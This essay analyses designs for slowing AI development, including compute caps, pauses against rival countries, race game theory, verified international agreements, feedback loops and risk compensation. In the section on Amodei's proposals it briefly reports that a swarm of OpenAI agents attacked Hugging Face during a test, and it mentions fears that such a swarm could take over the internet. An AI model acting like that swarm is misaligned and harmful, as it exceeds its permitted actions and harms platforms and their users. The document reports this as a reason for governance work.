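A government can prevent catch-up by limiting how much computing power laboratories use for research after a pause. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that returns after a year has four times its original computing power. If it uses one eighth of that for research instead of one half, it repeats its original path exactly, and every later capability arrives a year late. After a two-year pause, the share would have to be one thirty-second. The remaining computing power can go to customers or to safety research.

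Other designs slow the laboratory throughout and never stop it. The table compares them by Gan's equations. All but the first slowdown delay completion by 12 months, and safety research always gets its usual 5 percent of computing power, so the differences come from the timing alone:

| Design | Effective delay, months | Months in the upper half of capability | Risk if research achieves nothing | Risk at the fitted yield |
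|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 2.9 | 75% | 75% |
| Year's pause at the start, then half of computing power for research | 5.2 | 2.1 | 70% | 52% |
| The same pause, then research limited to its original path | 12 | 2.9 | 76% | 40% |
| Research share cut from 50 to 7.7 percent throughout | 12 | 3.8 | 80% | 47% |
| Amount of research computing fixed throughout, 11 percent above its initial level | 12 | 7.2 | 90% | 66% |

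A limit on the share of computing power becomes less effective as the total grows. It gains a year overall, but only about one month of that falls in the upper half of the capability range. A limit on the amount gains more than four months in that upper half, because it becomes tighter relative to the growing total.

The 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for slowing down over pausing, with the aim of gaining that late time. It describes a "critical window" of capabilities in which preparation is most useful but the worst dangers have not yet arrived. A short pause before the window adds no time inside it, and companies still catching up when they reach the window pass through it faster than they would have without the pause, as Gan's laboratory does.

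The essay therefore recommends slowing down before the window and staying slow until further preparation stops helping. It would do this mainly by capping the total computing power a company uses for research and development each year. The final training of models takes only about a tenth of that computing power, according to an estimate for one laboratory in one year. Most improvements in algorithms come from the rest, so a cap on training runs alone would leave them largely free to accumulate.

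The essay also proposes a tax below the cap that rises with the amount of research computing. As algorithms improve, companies become willing to pay more of the tax, which releases some of the overhang gradually but also means the tax slows progress less. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. Companies could earn a higher research cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely, and the government would adjust all the limits as evidence came in.

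Gan's equations support the essay's claim about time but not its preference for spending that time late. Of the four slowdowns, the fixed amount of research computing gives the laboratory the most months near the dangerous capabilities but also the highest risk. The extra months add state hazard, which makes up half of all hazard in Gan's scenario. If all the hazard came from advancing to new models, the fixed amount would leave a risk of about 49 percent, compared with 57 percent for the pause followed by catch-up. Research that becomes much more productive near the end would favour the fixed amount further. The essay warns that spending longer in the window can do net harm if nobody uses the time well, because thieves have longer to steal a powerful model and others have longer to copy it.

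An early pause followed by a limit on research does best in the table because the learning happens before the danger and the limit then prevents the rush. Gan's strictest version gives safety research all computing power for a year, and after that all the computing power the repeated path does not need. At the fitted yield, this leaves a 2 percent risk, but customers get no service until month 30. The essay also accepts that a complete pause may be right if danger appears abruptly, nobody can see it coming, preparation takes very long, or research is not much more useful close to the danger. Gan's main scenario assumes the last of these conditions.

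All of these designs have to withstand a growing overhang. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and each gains more by breaking the rules. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds the same problem in agreements between countries. With more computing power, a country that secretly resumes research needs less time to reach the level at which the others stopped, which leaves the others less time to respond. In one numerical example, cooperation can last until month 18.9 at most. The AI Futures Project calls the unused chips "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapses. Its plan for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to keep either side from using those chips in a race.

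A cap on research computing is also harder to check than a ban on large training runs. Research consists of many small experiments, and a company could label some of them as customer service or split into several firms, each with its own cap. Inspectors can compare a company's total computing power with what its customers use, and the limit on single training runs guards against the largest evasions. But caps on individual companies restrain only those that reach them, so companies further behind can close the gap.

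How a limit ends matters as much as how strict it is. Stein-Perlman advised governments to plan what follows a limit before they impose it, and preferred a gradually rising limit, or safety tests for large training runs, to a limit that expires on a set date. Gloor also suggested a threshold that rises over time. A rising limit lets companies use some of the new capacity each year, so less unused capacity builds up before the limit ends.

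A long slowdown may also shrink its own overhang. The 2026 essay notes that chipmakers improve their products partly through experience and large orders. A six-month limit on AI research would hardly affect them, but over five years, weaker demand could slow hardware progress and bring the effective delay closer to the nominal one. That would not happen if customers kept buying enough AI to use all the chips that chipmakers could supply.

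## How rivals change the effect of a slowdown

Most of the pauses considered so far involve a single laboratory, or an industry acting as one. Suppose instead that only the leading country's developers stop, and that a rival would need 12 months to reach their present level. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has, then stands still until the pause ends or the rival draws level, whichever comes first. For a pause of d months and a lead of L months,

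delay of the frontier = min(d, L).

If the leader is 12 months ahead of its rival, a six-month pause delays the frontier by six months and leaves a six-month lead. A 12-month pause delays the frontier by 12 months and leaves no lead. Pausing any longer puts the former leader behind without adding delay, because the rival is then advancing the frontier. If each year of delay is worth two percentage points, a three-year pause is therefore worth at most two points, not six, because the frontier arrives only one year late.

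### How long the lead is

Estimates of the American lead over China usually measure the lag, which differs slightly from the lead and is how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the lag was several months or more. The AI Futures Project, in *Why America Wins*, expected three to six months, and according to Gan the group now uses four to eight.

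The lead is longer than the lag if the rival learns from the leader. Copying gets harder as the gap closes, because less remains to copy, so a rival slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped. Gan uses this to explain how a lag of four to eight months can go with the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about 12 months to draw level. In Gan's model the rival's own research adds a fixed amount a to its capability each month, and diffusion (learning from the leader) closes a share δ of the remaining gap G. The lead is then

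L = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a,

and if the rival was keeping pace before the halt, the lead divided by the lag is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. When u is close to zero the two are equal. A lag of six months and a lead of 12 require a u of 3.9, which means that about 80 percent of the rival's progress comes from the leader.

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months corresponds to a lead of about 14 months if that share is right, but only seven if Chinese developers' progress doesn't depend on American work. Nobody has measured the share, and the formula leaves out growth in computing power, which would shorten the lead. A single company has less lead time to use for a slowdown than a country does, perhaps only the two to nine months in Greenblatt's plan.

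The cap applies to a full stop. A leader that only slows down stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the rival can through its own research. In Gan's scenario the leader can slow down a lot, because the rival's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the leader could cut the share it gives to capability research from 50 percent to just under 1 percent and keep its lead. If it cut the share to half a percent, the rival would pass it after about 20 months. But even a slowdown that keeps the leader in front shrinks the gap, so a later full stop would have to be shorter to preserve the lead.

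The timing of a slowdown also matters more when a rival is racing. Two of the regulations described earlier, the limit on risk and the rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period. In Gan's versions, they lower the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively. But the rival uses the late delay to catch up at the most dangerous levels, and the combined risk from both countries rises from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent. Compute floors that spread the delay over the whole period lower the combined risk to 41 percent. If this result holds, it is a serious objection to a single country adopting the limit on risk, which is the AI Futures Project's preferred option.

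A government can also lengthen the lead. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion, for instance with better security at the leading laboratories, adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, adds 1.3 months. If the leader spends the extra months on a longer pause, the combined risk falls from 29 percent to 18 percent with better security, or to 24 percent with chip restrictions.

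### Giving up safety to win

A developer that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, but competition may force it to cut safety instead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each developer has a given ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety. The model also includes enmity, e, the share of a safe outcome's value that a developer loses if someone else wins.

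Suppose all developers can see each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the chance of avoiding disaster, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s - Δ. Winning that way is worth s - Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 - e) × s, where e is the enmity between them. The runner-up therefore stays behind only if s is at most Δ/e. If they are complete enemies (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, the same lead allows safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

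More competitors raise the risk in this model, and so does more information. The table gives the average chance of disaster between complete enemies whose abilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability:

| Developers | Nobody knows any ability, even their own | Everyone knows every ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

When there are more developers, the two leading developers are more likely to be close together. Information about rivals' progress does harm because developers who can see that the race is close cut their safety precautions almost to nothing, while those who can't see this keep a moderate level.

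Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) added market structure to this kind of race. Gan (2026) summarises their result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writing that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to give to capability research. A company that arrives earlier gets its profits sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Arriving earlier also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but the company takes only a third of that added danger into account.

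In this model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.083. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, they would accept the extra month for a reduction of just 0.0025, because a shared delay doesn't change any company's chance of winning the prize. The common rule would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk from 75 percent to 6 percent. If the rule could add at most 12 months, a deadline that Gan uses elsewhere to test safety promises, the risk would be 47 percent.

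If one company alone adopts the pace of the common rule, it achieves about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the rule would. Its rivals cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. The rivals' response isn't proportional to the size of the slowdown. With Gan's baseline numbers, a very small slowdown doesn't change what rivals do, and with a smaller prize it would lead them to speed up.

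The risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four. However, Gan set the strength of the competition so that three companies would race at exactly the assumed full speed, so the model can't be evidence that competition explains the present pace. It shows how strong the competition would have to be to explain it.

### When firms can see each other stop

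At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that would all prefer to stop might not.

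In one model, two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk never falls as technology advances. Existing technology is harmless, so once both firms have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning profits.

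If one of two firms at the same level of technology stopped, the other could continue alone. Its profits would then grow by some percentage per unit of time, but it would risk losing everything at a rate equal to the hazard. The stopping threshold is the first level of technology at which the hazard is at least as large as that percentage gain, so the second firm would continue below the threshold and stop at it.

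If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past this threshold. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival has nothing to gain from going on alone. The firm therefore won't fall behind by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies that neither firm would want to abandon on its own. They also prove that at least one firm will go as far as it would if its rival had never started.

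The threshold can still be a very dangerous place to stop. In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a market that grows with technology. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, and the threshold is

(1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀],

where β is the growth of the market and γ measures how strongly a firm's share depends on being ahead. With their values of 0.2 for λ₀, 0.4 for κ and 0.3 for β, the danger by the time both firms reach the threshold is:

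| Importance of being ahead (γ) | Threshold | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 78% |

Both firms would be better off if they stopped together somewhat earlier. Neither can rely on the other to do so, because below the threshold the last firm still running would rather continue.

Next, Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop arrives late. A firm that stops first now loses ground to a rival that hasn't heard yet, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In their numerical example, two racing firms would survive for one unit of time on average, and this equilibrium exists only if the news takes more than 15 units to arrive. Stopping together is worth over eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance that the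 rival will hear in time makes it worthwhile to stop. With shorter delays, each firm would still rather stop second, so both wait, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

The example is so forgiving because each firm is certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be of a kind that never stops. If news takes two units of time on average, their formulas give three zones of trust:

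| Belief that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both firms may stop at once, or both may race to disaster |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms rarely race forever, and more rarely as trust grows |

More transparency can make matters worse here. With a belief of 8 percent, two rational firms can agree on a date and both stop if news takes three units of time to arrive. If it takes one and a half, the agreement fails because each firm loses less by waiting, so it prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster. If news takes half a unit, a firm can stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow, so the race can end again. A government that improves monitoring only halfway could therefore do harm, at least where trust is low.

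In the static race, information about rivals only made matters worse. Its effect is less simple in Fudenberg and Koh's model because developers there can learn that a rival has stopped and respond, whereas developers in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model learn how close the race is before making a single choice.

Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out most of what made a pause valuable in the earlier sections. Its firms do no safety research, so time alone doesn't reduce the danger. They can't pause and restart, and they start level, so neither has a lead to use up by pausing. Existing AI systems pose no danger in the model. It also omits changing beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, which drive investment too. Adding safety research would probably give firms a reason to stop sooner, while adding danger from existing systems would weaken the reward for stopping at all. Fudenberg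 and Koh suggest that the model might apply to the United States and China, but a country can threaten to restart if it catches a rival cheating, which these firms can't do.

### Slowing alone, at home or with China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sorts slowdowns by who has to take part. Amodei thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Amodei had changed position by September 2026 because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, and argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

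First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The commitment that Anthropic made alone lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises, including any later promise about speed. It doesn't slow anything, so a company can make it without giving up its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,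 Karpf adds that bank supervisors, which Amodei uses as a precedent for the evaluators, have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

A domestic agreement would address the competition between companies that drives Gan's three-company race. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to get developers to pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or follow the decision of a shared auditor, or a government could require them by law to pause. The paper warns that an agreement among competitors may break antitrust law.

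In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord does not mention speed. Gan estimates its effect if it led every company to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The companies would race harder because the race would be safer, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on pace, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

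Even a perfect agreement among American developers would be limited by the country's lead over China. If Epoch AI's average lag is a good guide, they could stop for 7 to 14 months before China drew level, which is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. Amodei answers that pacing means slower progress and does not require a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. It proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the essay, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of that limit internally.

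If the rival cooperates, the cap disappears. In Gan's scenario, a race between two countries carries a combined risk of 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent. If both countries pause, it falls to 27 percent, so an agreement lowers the risk very little in the first year. An agreement helps more after that, when the leader could no longer pause alone. A joint pause of two years reduces the risk to 7 percent, and one of three years reduces it to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish safely also ends the danger from the other. If the second country's takeoff continues to completion regardless, the risk with a two-year joint pause is 79 percent.

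The most detailed plan for such a pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

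Gan's model of agreements tests whether two governments would keep such a bargain. In the baseline, a country gets a value of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other side restarts and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, since

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5.

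Inspectors have to detect cheating before the cheater catches up. As computing power builds up, the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, so more inspections are needed. The agreement ends at month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.9 months and inspections cost as much as either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. But if the follower has as much computing power as the leader and needs nothing from the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline inspection cost no agreement holds even at the start.

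Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier. When Gan's game uses the scenario's 80 percent risk for a race, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The rival knows this, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. These dates depend on invented payoffs, and the game assumes that passing the leader's frozen level is decisive in itself, although in this scenario the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. But the window shrinks whatever the payoffs are, and Plan A has to last five years despite this.

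Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement had other objections to the plan. One expects researchers to discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on hardware too modest for chip inspectors to notice, and wants to restrict what researchers may publish. Each government could then run an efficient method without the other knowing. Someone pointed out in reply that the plan already includes efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and another reader estimated that about 90 percent of that progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Another reader would let algorithms improve and limit the supply of chips instead, expecting that to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. With fewer chips, less unused computing power would build up during the pause, and Gan's window would close more slowly.

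Governments can prepare for an agreement before they want one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends in its plan for managing automated AI research that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop verification measures.

### Less careful rivals

A common argument against any slowdown is that it hands control to developers who care less about safety, or to governments that would misuse AI. Leavy (2026) makes this argument against Amodei in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, though Amodei shares the worry. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. IFP makes a milder version of the argument in its criteria for policy, advising against systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.

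The argument is sound if the pause lasts longer than the lead, but weak if the pause is much shorter. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful leader faces a 40 percent risk, and that each month of a pause removes 5 percent of the risk that remains. A less careful rival would face a 60 percent risk, and would keep the lead if it got in front. Suppose also that the current lead is equally likely to be anything from 8 to 16 months.

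| Length of the leader's pause | Risk if the leader stays ahead | Chance that the rival gets in front | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 4 months | 34% | 0 | 34% |
| 8 months | 29% | 0 | 29% |
| 10 months | 26% | 25% | 35% |
| 12 months | 24% | 50% | 42% |
| 16 months | 20% | 100% | 60% |

The first eight months of a pause lower the risk by 11 points, and the next eight raise it by 31. A 12-month pause, which matches the expected lead, is worse than none. Someone who saw the first few months lower the risk would be wrong to expect later months to do the same, and an opponent of slowing down would be wrong to infer from a 16-month pause that a four-month one also raises the risk.

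In the example, the case against a pause depends entirely on the careless rival's risk being 20 points higher than the careful leader's. If the rival's risk were also 40 percent, no pause, however long, would raise the overall risk above 40 percent. The 20-point gap is an assumption. Gan also assumes a gap, with the follower learning about safety at half the leader's rate, but nobody has measured the gap between American and Chinese developers.

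People who fear Chinese control of AI may be worried about a harm other than an accident. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe leaves that harm out, so they would need to count it separately as a consequence of losing the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how an advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. How much of its lead a country should be willing to use up by slowing down depends on how harmful losing it would be.

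## Feedback between expected timelines, racing and readiness

Rivals, investors, voters and developers all react to a slowdown. When their reactions change the pace of AI again, they create a feedback loop. A reinforcing loop adds to the original change, and a balancing loop offsets part of it.

### Loop gain

The loop gain, g, is the fraction of a change that comes back through the loop as a further change in the same quantity. Suppose a policy delays AI by 12 months and g is 0.3. The delay discourages investors, and the money they withhold delays AI by another 3.6 months. Those 3.6 months discourage them a little more, which adds 1.1 months, and so on. The series adds up to

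total effect = direct effect / (1 - g)

for any g below 1, which gives 17.1 months here. If g is -0.5, the first reaction takes back 6 months, the next returns 3, and the delay settles at 8. These gains are illustrations, as are the others in this table:

| Loop gain | Total delay from a direct delay of 12 months |
|---|---|
| -0.5 | 8 months |
| 0 | 12 months |
| 0.3 | 17.1 months |
| 0.6 | 30 months |
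| 0.8 | 60 months |
| 0.9 | 120 months |

When two loops act on the same delay, their combined effect depends on the sum of their gains and can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects. Two loops with gains of 0.3 each have a combined gain of 0.6, which lengthens a 12-month delay to 30 months. Each loop alone would add 5.1 months, so adding their separate effects would give only 22.3 months. Adding effects can even get the direction wrong. Loops of 0.3 and -0.5 have a combined gain of -0.2, which shortens the 12-month delay to 10 months. Alone, the first would add 5.1 months and the second would remove 4, so adding their effects would give a longer delay of 13.1 months.

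A feedback loop with a constant gain multiplies every delay by the same factor, so a two-year delay still has twice the effect of a one-year delay. The relationship becomes nonlinear because the gain changes with the size and date of a delay, and because reactions take time. With a gain of 0.6, a 12-month delay grows to 19.2 months after the first reaction and 23.5 after the second. If AI arrives before the third reaction, the delay stays well short of the 30 months it would eventually approach.

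Every loop consists of links, and its gain is the product of their strengths, so one weak link makes the whole loop weak.

### Expected dates and investment

People invest in powerful AI when they expect it soon, and their investment brings it sooner. A delay should make investors expect their returns later and spend less, which would delay powerful AI further.

Theory supports the link from money to speed. In the model of competing firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster changes direction at a critical market size. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can also help or harm safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with computing power. In its model, a subsidy for a developer much more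 careful than its rivals often makes AI safer, but a subsidy for one only somewhat more careful can do harm.

The effect of expected timelines on investment is harder to measure. Companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, but some of that is to serve current customers, so the spending doesn't show how much they would cut if they expected advanced AI to arrive a year later than they do now.

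A rough calculation suggests a small gain. Suppose 24 months of research remain, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, and investors discount future returns by 10 percent a year. A one-year delay then makes the payoff worth about 9 percent less. If investors cut spending on computing power by the same 9 percent, research slows by almost 5 percent and takes 1.2 months longer. The gain is 1.2/12, or about 0.1. For a gain of 0.3, the one-year delay would have to reduce computing power by about 24 percent.

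Investors might cut that much if they took the delay as a sign that the government would step in again, or they might cut nothing if companies spent the pause earning money from existing models.

Investors' reactions can lengthen an early slowdown but hardly affect a late one. With only six months of research left, the same 9 percent cut adds about 0.3 months, a gain of 0.02. Even that is an overestimate, because companies would already own most of the chips they needed.

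An acceleration sets off the same loop in the other direction, since a breakthrough that makes AI look closer attracts money. But companies that already put most of their cash into capital spending can cut that spending more easily than raise it, so the loop is probably weaker at present for accelerations than for delays.

### Close races and safety work

When a leader slows down, its lead shrinks, and it may then cut safety work and speed up again. This balancing loop counteracts the delay and also reduces readiness. The race models in the previous section predict this response, but real people may not behave that way.

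*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this on 338 people playing a game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

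Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead.

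In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time chose it about 65 percent of the time after the rival did, so one player's choice changes the probability of the other choosing Unsafe by about 0.15. A full feedback loop passes through both players, so a rough estimate of its gain is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.02. Copying alone is far too weak to make this race run away. Falling behind adds to this effect, but the evidence for that is weaker, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a company that causes a catastrophe harms everyone.

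A shrinking lead can also change what the follower does. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind and only moderately hostile holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. So when the leader gives up its last month of lead, unlike any earlier month, a second country becomes willing to take the risk.

Going faster may not protect the lead, though. A legal article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If China gets 80 percent of its progress from the United States, as Gan's figures imply, it would soon share much of any American acceleration.

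### When safer methods lead to faster development

Better safety methods can make developers willing to build more capable systems. Economists call this risk compensation, and a standard example is the driver who goes faster after putting on a seatbelt.

*Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a web tool that the research group Modeling Cooperation built around a model by Robert Trager and colleagues. In the model, a company can improve its system's performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough lets the company build the same system more safely, or a better system at the old level of risk. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets still save lives because people offset only part of the added safety by taking more risks. AI companies also have to beat their rivals, and in the model that pressure can lead them to take enough extra risk to cancel the whole safety gain.

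How much a safety improvement lowers the risk depends on how much performance a company could still add. If a company already builds the most capable system it can, it can't use the extra safety to go faster, so every improvement lowers the risk. Safety research may therefore help most with reckless companies, which are already at that limit. With more careful companies, a small improvement may not lower the risk at all, and only a large one is sure to.

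A simple model shows how this makes the value of safety research nonlinear. Suppose a company chooses a level of capability C given safety knowledge S, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(-C/S). The company values a good outcome at C + 1, where the 1 is what it has without new AI, and values a catastrophe at zero. Its best choice is C = S - 1, but it can't go beyond a capability of 3.

| Safety knowledge | Risk if capability stays at 1 | Capability the company chooses | Risk at that capability |
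|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 22% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 12% | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 6% | 3 | 17% |

At fixed capability, each doubling of safety knowledge lowers the risk. If the company can change capability in response, more safety knowledge first raises the risk, because it makes building something dangerous worthwhile. The risk falls only after the company reaches its limit, and safety knowledge has to triple, from 2 to 6, to bring it back to 39 percent. An estimate of the benefit of safety research made at one end of the table would therefore be badly wrong at the other.

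*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, takes the idea to its extreme by comparing safety measures to chalk that helps a climber get higher before an inevitable fall. If an AI system is sure to fail eventually, and failure is worse the more powerful the system is, then a measure that postpones the first failure makes things worse. The argument is valid, but the premise that failure is inevitable is very strong. The comparison no longer holds if safety research can prevent failure altogether, as it sometimes does in Gan's model. It also leaves out the possibility that people use the extra time to decide not to build more powerful systems.

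Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In the competitive model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner is determined in a particular way. A partial offset is much more plausible. Gan's estimate for the White House accord allowed for a partial offset, and the estimated risk still fell. Nobody has measured the offset for actual AI companies.

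### How a pause changes later politics

A slowdown also affects whether governments will slow AI again. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire.

Pushing for a pause in AI development can make a later pause less likely. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If governments ignore the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning may lose their credibility. The campaign may also provoke AI companies into uniting against safety researchers, or make AI so partisan an issue that careful rules become impossible.

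Efforts to slow or regulate AI can also change who develops it. Talk of a pause can persuade governments that the technology is strategically vital, which intensifies the race. A pause in one country can move the work to less careful developers elsewhere or drive it underground, and an exemption for national security can move it into the military. Badly designed rules may also add paperwork without reducing the danger. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers some theoretical support for this last concern. In its model, a weak standard that covers only the firms adapting an AI system for particular uses can backfire, while suitable standards for those firms and the original developer improve safety and performance.

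Finally, a short pause may become a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests that each time the restart date arrives, the people in charge may think "not today", like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even consistent people could keep extending the pause if the decision always fell to a new group who were neither old nor ill and had time to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the decision.

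The loop-gain formula handles these routes badly because it multiplies the direct effect. If everyone ignores a call for a pause, the direct delay is zero months, so the formula gives a total of zero, even though the call could make a later pause harder to get. Political reactions can also reverse an effect, whereas a balancing loop with g below zero can only shrink it. This is because people respond to the campaign, the law or the enforcement as well as to the number of months gained.

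Bostrom gives no probabilities for the 14 routes and notes that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for instance by winning money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause. The risks also depend on the type of pause. A leading company that pauses only until a rival catches up avoids most of them, because the pause needs no enforcement agency and has a clear end. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

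A first slowdown can also make the next one easier. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with simple rules and building up to harder ones. For example, companies would first set aside 5 percent of their computing power for published safety research, a share small enough to do little harm if they misused it. Auditors would adjust the rules until they worked, and only then raise the share to 25 percent. The United States could later tighten its limits if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up. These steps would give inspectors practice and each government some evidence about the other. In the race experiment, players were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played Safe, which offers slight support for this kind of trust.

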